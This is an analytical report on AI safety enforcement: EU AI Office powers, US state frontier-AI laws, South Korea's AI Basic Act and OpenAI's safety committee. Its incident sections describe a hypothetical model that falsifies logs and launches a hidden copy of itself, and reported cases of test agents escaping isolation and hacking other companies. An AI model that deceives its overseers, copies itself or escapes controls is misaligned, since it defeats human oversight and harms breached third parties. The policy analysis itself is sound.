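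Paragraph 1(c), on restricting or withdrawing a model, is subject only to the general requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would still have to justify such a drastic step in court, and an evaluation would be the natural evidence.

### The emergency power

The procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

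This would put the Commission near the top of the scale of powers, since it could stop a release before anyone in Europe had used the model. But a company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted. Article 101 lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine, and neither that article nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only settles how it does this in an emergency. No court has had to decide the point yet.

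### One case from request to fine

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. An American developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover releases a model in Europe in January 2027. Customers soon report that agents built on it have been breaking into other companies' systems.

The office might begin with a structured dialogue, though it doesn't have to. The Commission then sends a request under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. It sends its test results, which don't explain the break-ins.

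The Commission next adopts a decision requiring access to the model. The decision has to specify the technical means and a time limit. The Commission also appoints outside experts. The company may object in writing to an expert who lacks independence, and the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The company may also challenge the decision in court, but a lawsuit does not by itself suspend it.

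The evaluation finds that the model's safeguards fail whenever an agent works for more than a few hours. In a second structured dialogue, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding, and the case could end there. In this example, the company offers only a warning to customers. The Commission then asks it to fix the safeguards and restrict access until it has done so, but the company refuses.

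The Commission then opens proceedings for a fine and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, but may not share it with their client. If the Commission concludes from the answer that it has no case, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision.

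Otherwise the Commission can impose a fine of up to €600 million, the sum used earlier to calculate how likely a fine must be to deter a company. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made, including those under the code of practice.

Apart from the 21 days, the rules set few time limits for either side. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. That period restarts each time the Commission takes a step such as sending a request, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. A case like this one could easily continue after the model it concerns is no longer in use.

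### What the courts add

The company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount. The court can therefore cancel, reduce or raise the fine without having to send the case back to the Commission. A company that appeals takes some risk that the fine will go up, but in principle the prospect of judges examining the evidence also discourages the Commission from bringing weak cases.

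The Commission doesn't need a judge's permission to impose a fine. But an appeal may take years, and time spent in court doesn't count towards the limitation period. Court review makes the power to fine fairer and more durable, but the delay weakens its deterrent effect.

### What the Omnibus moved, and what it postponed

An EU law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, a few days before the AI Office's new powers took effect. It enlarged the office's role and delayed some of the rules that the office will enforce. The European Parliament had approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

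The enlargement concerns AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models, such as chatbots. The office was already responsible for systems that a developer built on its own model. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasons for extending this to systems built by another company in the same corporate group. The office also became responsible for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

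National authorities kept responsibility for some systems that a specialist regulator already supervises, and for most businesses that use AI systems. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has four months to say whether it will, and to explain a refusal. The European Commission had argued that central supervision would spare developers from dealing with many authorities.

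The office gained stronger powers over these systems than it has over models. Under Article 75a, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether it is necessary. The office can also make a company that broke the rules pay the full cost of the investigation.

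Another new tool is a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover for as long as a breach continues (*Digital Omnibus on AI*), so a company could not pay once and carry on. At the highest rate, the total passes 3 percent of yearly turnover after 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05). The same guide describes the new chapter as covering providers of models, but Article 75a deals with AI systems, so it is doubtful whether the daily penalty could apply to a company that only supplies a model to others.

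Inspections are also limited to premises in the EU, and most frontier developers train their models in the United States or China.

The delays mostly affect "high-risk" AI, the Act's term for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, or in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
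| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

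The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Some of the office's new work will have little effect until those duties apply. For example, the Commission is now responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, if the office supervises them and they need an outside assessment. It can withhold permission, but the duties it would check those systems against don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

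The Omnibus also removed the Commission's minor power to approve the code of practice for general-purpose models through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law. The legislators considered this power unnecessary because the code has limited legal effect, but without it the Commission has one fewer way to make the voluntary code firmer.

The Omnibus reform did not change the duties for general-purpose models or their starting date. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) also says that the August start of enforcement was unchanged. People who feared the Omnibus would weaken control of frontier models had more reason to worry about the office's resources than its legal powers.

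### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but at least some must have gone out earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

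The office sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received this second set, which mainly concerns copyright. Other reports apply that figure to both subjects. The number of companies that had to answer questions about safety is therefore uncertain, and may well be much smaller than 30.

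The Commission has not named the developers that received requests. Virkkunen said some developers received none because the office had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models received one. When asked about OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission confirmed only that it had been in contact with both about cybersecurity (*More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections*).

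The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which casts doubt on whether they were binding. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple request" and is liable only if it answers with false or misleading information. Article 91, which covers models, does not seem to distinguish simple requests from formal requests "by decision", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that answering requests would become mandatory in August, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. Providers probably had to reply, though a company that refused might cite the title in its defence.

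In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its requests. Arab 48 stressed that a request does not mean the Commission has found a breach. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, while Mätzler's article of 2 December presents them as the start of active enforcement. No formal case against a model provider appears to have followed by then, but companies and the Commission could be dealing with each other privately.

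The requests came after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, and an official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally" (Foo, 2026). They may have gone to the Commission first because they expected its powers to start within days. They may also have wanted to keep a good relationship with a regulator they already knew.

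### Staff, experts and money

The office had more than 140 staff in the months before the powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to Piotr Müller, a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit was less than half the size of the UK institute, which has no legal powers.

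At the end of July, the Commission announced that a further 38 people would monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). It is unclear how many were new recruits and how many came from other parts of the Commission.

The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become its lead scientific adviser. Panel members can carry out evaluations without going through the usual selection procedure, which could save time. But the office still needs permanent staff to read the replies, run the cases and defend them in court.

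How stretched the office is depends on the number of providers, which the Commission doesn't appear to have published. Thirty companies is a reasonable minimum. The original safety unit would have about 1.3 people per company if it had to cover all thirty, or five per company if it could concentrate on eight developers of the most advanced models (eight is only an illustration). Neither figure is large compared with the legal and technical departments of a company such as Google. The office's budget is also unclear, partly because the office is not a separate agency with its own accounts.

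Legislators also seem to have doubted that the office would have enough resources. A recital in the Omnibus states that the Commission should give it adequate people, money and technical resources, including enough permanent experts. Recitals explain a law but are not binding on their own, and this one does not change the EU's budget process.

The office has made it easier for outsiders to submit evidence, which its small staff needs. Employees and contractors of AI companies can report problems anonymously, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider. Other members of the public can use a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A researcher with no professional link to a company therefore has no formal channel of this kind for reporting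 a dangerous flaw in its model.

### Too early to judge, or too weak to act?

The absence of fines in 2026 is weak evidence that the AI Office is timid, because it has had its enforcement powers for only about four months. It sent its first requests within weeks, and a careful investigation of a complex model would probably take longer than the time since then. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as he says happened under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

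Critics can point to President Trump's resentment of the EU's fines on American technology companies, as most of the frontier developers the office supervises are American. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicts that the new powers will add to existing tensions. In April, the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association also lobbied the Commission over its draft procedural rules, saying they needed "significant improvements" (CCIA Europe (2026)). The final version still allows very deep access to models.

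The Commission's use of other laws suggests it is willing to confront American companies. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X, under the law on online platforms, over sexualised images made with X's AI tool, Grok. In late July, while preparing to enforce the AI Act, it fined large technology companies billions of euros. But those cases rely on experienced teams and well-tested law. A first case against a frontier developer would need technical evidence of a kind the AI Office has never had to defend in court.

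The concern about staff is more convincing than the claim that politics has already weakened enforcement, because there is little direct evidence for that claim. A staff shortage would first lead to slow reviews and few evaluations, but secrecy makes both hard to see. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office is carefully working through the August replies or has put them aside. The Commission could reduce this doubt without harming an investigation by publishing how many companies replied on time, how many it asked for more information and how many models it has evaluated.

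## Can the offices created by laws in US states and South Korea enforce them?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois let state officials seek penalties from a large frontier developer that conceals a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework, but none of these laws lets them stop a dangerous model. South Korea's science minister can order a company to end a breach of the country's AI law, but the ministry has put off almost all enforcement until at least January 2027.

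| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | South Korea (AI Basic Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | January 2026 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Much the same | Much the same | Developers and providers of several kinds of AI |
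| Office in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
| Who brings the case | Attorney General | Attorney General, and the office for some provisions | Attorney General | The minister |
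| Money for the work | None in the Act | Charges on large developers | Fees from large developers | The ministry's budget |

### California's Office of Emergency Services

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law created no new AI agency and gave the reporting work to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes.

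The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This last duty covers powerful models that a company never puts on the market, which the EU's rules may miss.

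The office can expect these summaries and reports of serious incidents, but the Act does not let it question a developer further, inspect the developer's records or test a model. The Attorney General can investigate companies under general powers from other laws.

The Act's most useful clause lets California penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework, which is normally a voluntary promise. The company still writes the framework, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must cover ten subjects, including incident response, but the Act sets no minimum safety standard for most of them, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

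In California, penalties depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million each. A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could owe up to $600 million. California's fines could add up over several violations, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but a single fine is too small to deter a company with much to gain.

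Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but may face no fine, because the penalty clause covers only developers with revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 provides no money or staff for the Office of Emergency Services, though the legislature could provide them in a budget. Without them, the office still has to find people who can understand a report about a frontier model. It is unclear whether the Attorney General has brought a case under the Act.

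### New York's office without a name

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

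The amendments removed an audit requirement and added a new office. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an earlier version under which large developers had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results with redactions and send them to the state's emergency services division. The new office is in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that this office, rather than the Attorney General, will receive the developers' safety reports.

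The office can adopt rules to implement the Act, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services mostly lacks. For example, the office could specify what an incident report must contain without another vote in the legislature. A company could challenge a rule that went beyond the Act. The definition reproduced by IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information, calls the new body simply "an office", but it will have more legal authority over developers than the US centre has gained under any of its three names.

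The office answers to the state's superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints, so it is not independent of the governor. The office and the Attorney General can each enforce certain provisions, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay charges that cover the office's administrative costs, according to BillTrack50. California's office lacks this source of money. It is not clear how many people the New York office will employ or how many of them will have worked with AI models.

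### One incident, two states

A hypothetical incident shows what happens to a report. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at the $20 billion developer discover that a model doing research inside the company has been falsifying its activity logs. Nobody has been hurt, but the false entries hid a second copy of the model, which it had started on a rented server.

The company has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition concerns actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A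 company that decides its model posed no such risk doesn't have to report the deception.

In this example the company decides that it must report. These are its deadlines, counting from the discovery:

| Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m., in both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The police or another appropriate public authority |
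| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services |

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of who may halt an AI system and on what evidence, found that neither law specifies what the recipient should do with the report. This is slightly too strong for California, whose Act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report from a developer and include the incident in an anonymous yearly summary for the governor and legislature. The office or the Attorney General may also forward the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets.

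But the Act doesn't explain what a review involves. An official could read the report, file it and count it in the yearly summary, and the office would have done everything the law requires. Perez is right on the more important point, that neither law ensures the recipient has the knowledge, capacity or authority to intervene.

New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items for an incident report as California's law does, and the office must publish a yearly report too. The office might be able to use its rule-making power to require a developer to send further details as an investigation goes on. However, it could not order the company to shut down the model or the copy on the rented server.

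If the developer reports on time and truthfully, it has met its duty to report even if the model is still running. California's Attorney General could act if the report was late or missing, or if the developer had made a misleading public statement about the risk. If the developer's framework also promises to shut down any model that evades monitoring, leaving the model running would break the framework and could cost the developer up to $1 million per violation.

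California may still send the report to the federal government, which has more power and used export controls in June 2026 to cut off access to two Anthropic models. Federal officials would decide whether to act on the report.

A July 2026 case shows how uncertain California's definition of a reportable incident is. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody is known to have died, so OpenAI's duty to report the incident probably depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The agents had evaded the controls meant to isolate them, but OpenAI could argue that this didn't meet the definition. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

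### Would a power to stop models help?

California's legislature voted for stronger controls in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every copy under their control, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Perez notes that the closest thing to a shutdown requirement in American AI law is now a California rule about labelling AI-generated output. If a customer modifies an AI system so that it can no longer label its output, the company that licensed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using it. No similar rule applies to a dangerous model that can still label its output.

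Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models classified under his instructions. In 632 of them, somebody could in principle have stopped the system but lacked the means. The missing means was legal authority in 506 of these cases and technology in the other 126. Among the 35 such cases involving the most autonomous systems, however, it was technology in 30 and legal authority in only 5.

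The figures are rough, since Perez counted harms from faked images and similar content as legal gaps, and other researchers might not. But they suggest that a legal power to stop models would not be enough to handle incidents like the hypothetical one. California would also have to require developers to build and maintain a way to stop an autonomous model, as SB 1047 would have done.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

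Illinois will require the audit that New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent third party to audit them each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this duty as having no equivalent in California or New York.

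The audit checks whether the company meets the Act's requirements for its safety framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor therefore doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully, an example of what Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as under the White House accord. But the Act requires this audit, and a developer that skips it may have to pay a penalty.

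Only the Illinois Attorney General can bring a case. The state's emergency management agency runs the reporting system, issues guidance and publishes a yearly report with suggested changes to the law. Developers must report incidents to both offices within 72 hours of learning facts that give them a reasonable belief that one occurred (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois Attorney General can therefore start work at once, while California's has to rely on another office to pass the report on.

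In September 2026 California chose a voluntary approach to outside assessment when Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these organisations as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

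The two laws give California more control over auditors than over developers. An auditor that wants the state's approval will have to meet its standards. But the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary, so a developer can apparently refuse an assessment. The laws could still help if Illinois accepts auditors from California's registry, or if a later law makes the assessments compulsory, as the federal FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers.

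### South Korea's institute and its minister

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the national AI Safety Institute a legal basis for carrying out safety assessments, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The British and American bodies have no such basis in statute.

South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT holds the enforcement powers. Under Article 40, the minister can demand data or order an investigation after a complaint or a suspected breach. If the investigation confirms a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. The institute can give technical advice, but a company that defies only the institute does not appear to face a penalty.

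*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, argued that the legislature should authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use, monitor their failures and publish the results. ITIF also wanted to lighten the rules for companies by replacing much of the Act's paperwork with measurable targets. Publishing results would give the institute some public influence, but the minister would still issue the orders.

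The Act covers far more companies than the American state laws. It applies to developers and to businesses that offer AI products, and it covers three categories of AI: generative, high-impact (used in areas such as public services and student assessment) and high-performance. Companies have to manage safety risks throughout a system's life and monitor and respond to accidents. Providers of high-impact AI must also assign people to oversee it.

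South Korea's penalties are very small. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won and lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users about AI as the Act requires, failing to appoint a local representative when a foreign company must have one, and disobeying a corrective order. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds a fourth, refusing an inspection. A company can be fined for breaching a safety duty only if it then ignores the minister's order to correct the breach.

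The hypothetical developer would earn enough to pay the maximum fine in about half a minute. An order to stop offering a service in South Korea could cost much more, but a company willing to pay a fine of 30 million won might delay obeying it. Companies with a Korean business to protect have other reasons to stay on good terms with the ministry.

During the first year, even these powers are mostly on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year in which it will generally not investigate or fine companies, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. The law firm Shin & Kim reports that corrective orders are also on hold. A short grace period is reasonable for a law that covers so many companies, but the ministry can decide how long this one lasts.

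South Korea's strongest emergency power predates the AI Basic Act. Since 2020, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no particular body has to prepare to use it. The AI Basic Act could have assigned that preparation to the new institute, but it only provides for research into how such a shutdown might work.

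### Can disclosure work without a stronger office?

Supporters of the American laws can argue that this focus on the receiving office misses the laws' purpose. SB 53 is a disclosure law, and the legislature wrote in its opening findings that it wanted more transparency. Employees, journalists, customers and other governments can judge a company against its published safety framework, and they can act even if the Office of Emergency Services does nothing.

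Some enforcement can happen through the courts. In California, employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. If the employee wins, a judge can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. These rights may be more useful than the $1 million fine, because employees could know about a hidden incident before any official does. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act doesn't, according to DLA Piper (2026).

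Disclosure can also lead to stronger laws, and states have already improved on one another's. New York shortened California's 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois kept the shorter deadline and added mandatory audits, less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Federal preemption could interrupt this process, which helps explain why state lawmakers have fought it.

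The argument is convincing for the documents that companies must publish, because journalists can compare a company's framework with its conduct. It is much weaker for incident reports, which stay confidential in both California and New York. Journalists can't ask why an office ignored a report they have never seen, and a person harmed by a model might not know that the developer had reported a similar problem months earlier.

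Keeping incident reports confidential is useful because a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat an incident, and companies may be franker if their competitors can't read it. The yearly summaries are meant to give lawmakers some of the information without these risks, but there are so few frontier developers that officials may have to leave out a great deal to keep a summary anonymous. California's Office of Emergency Services must start producing its summaries in 2027.

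## When AI companies restructure their safety boards and frameworks, who can stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release over the chief executive's objection, and its chair has testified that the committee formally requested two delays. OpenAI would need California's consent to end the agreement that protects this power. Anthropic needed no outside consent in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development. Management seems to have made that year's best-known decisions to stop a release, including OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

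| Arrangement | Can it stop a release against the chief executive's wishes? | Can the company remove it without outside consent? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone, but changes to the committee's authority seem to require only notice |
| OpenAI's safety teams and advisory group | No, they work for management | Yes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Yes |
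| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirectly, by choosing directors | Stockholders can change its powers if a large enough majority agrees |
| Outside evaluators working inside the companies | No | Probably, when their contracts end |

### How OpenAI's committee gained its power

OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after news that the company had dissolved a prominent safety team. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and three other directors led the committee, which would make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, and the committee could not stop a release.

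That September, Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board would have the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. This was a substantive change, even though the committee kept its name. But OpenAI's own board had made the change and could have reversed it at any time.

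OpenAI's history gave people reason to doubt that a board could overrule Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The directors used their formal power to dismiss him in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

### What the attorneys general made binding

A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, and in 2024 the company planned a restructuring that would have ended this control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had some leverage because state attorneys general supervise charities. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions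 Delaware set for not objecting.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025, contains similar conditions in more detail. The committee stays in the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests.

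Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The committee could already delay a release, but the agreements made that power harder to remove. Before October 2025, the board could have abolished it without telling anyone outside.

If the committee halted a model and Altman wanted to release it anyway, the nonprofit could enforce its contract with the company and replace the company's directors. If the nonprofit did nothing, California's attorney general could take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides have agreed to settle disputes under the memorandum. The court could decide whether OpenAI had kept its agreement without judging whether the model was safe. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach.

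OpenAI might find it easier to weaken the committee beforehand. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the clause doesn't require the state's consent or a minimum notice period. A change in who controls the company, by comparison, requires at least 21 days' notice. Under the same clause, however, the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. A judge could reasonably conclude that OpenAI may adjust the committee's authority but may not abolish it. No court appears to have considered the question.

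The memorandum also gives committee members no fixed terms and no protection from removal. The nonprofit's board could therefore replace a strict member with a more lenient one without changing the committee's written powers.

### How the committee has used its power

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter declined to tell Fortune whether his committee had ever halted a release.

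In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and accepts that OpenAI is complying with the clause on halting releases.

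Sworn testimony is better evidence than a company's press release, and it largely answers Weissman's point. But Kolter gave no details about the models, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed during them. It is also unclear whether the committee has ever insisted on a delay that management opposed.

The power to stop a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, because OpenAI's agents did the damage before any release. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the agents' hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed such tests three days later, shortly before the attack.

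A committee that only approves releases could not have prevented this. OpenAI's committee also oversees how the company develops models, but OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could have halted the test. They also don't know whether management had told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack.

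The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff of their own. California's memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Without staff, committee members depend on the managers they oversee to explain the evidence. They may ask good questions, but they can't easily find anything management has missed.

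The committee gained expertise in September 2026 when Paul Christiano joined it. He was still head of AI safety at the US centre in July. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and called these figures rough statements of belief. A member with these views is unlikely to approve releases automatically.

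Christiano's arrival may also help make the nonprofit's board more independent of the company. Apart from Kolter, the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. Delaware and California gave the nonprofit until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on its board. Christiano would satisfy Delaware's condition if he has not also joined the company's board. California requires a "current" director, which, read literally, means someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025.

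### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams?

The staff who test OpenAI's models work for management, which can reorganize them as it likes. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining staff and research into other groups. That October the company also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI, and its staff moved to other teams.

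In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated whether models posed severe or catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, and neither shows whether OpenAI lost capacity for safety testing. It did if the specialists now divide their time between safety tests and product work. If they kept their jobs, computing power and access to models, the change was mainly to the organisation chart.

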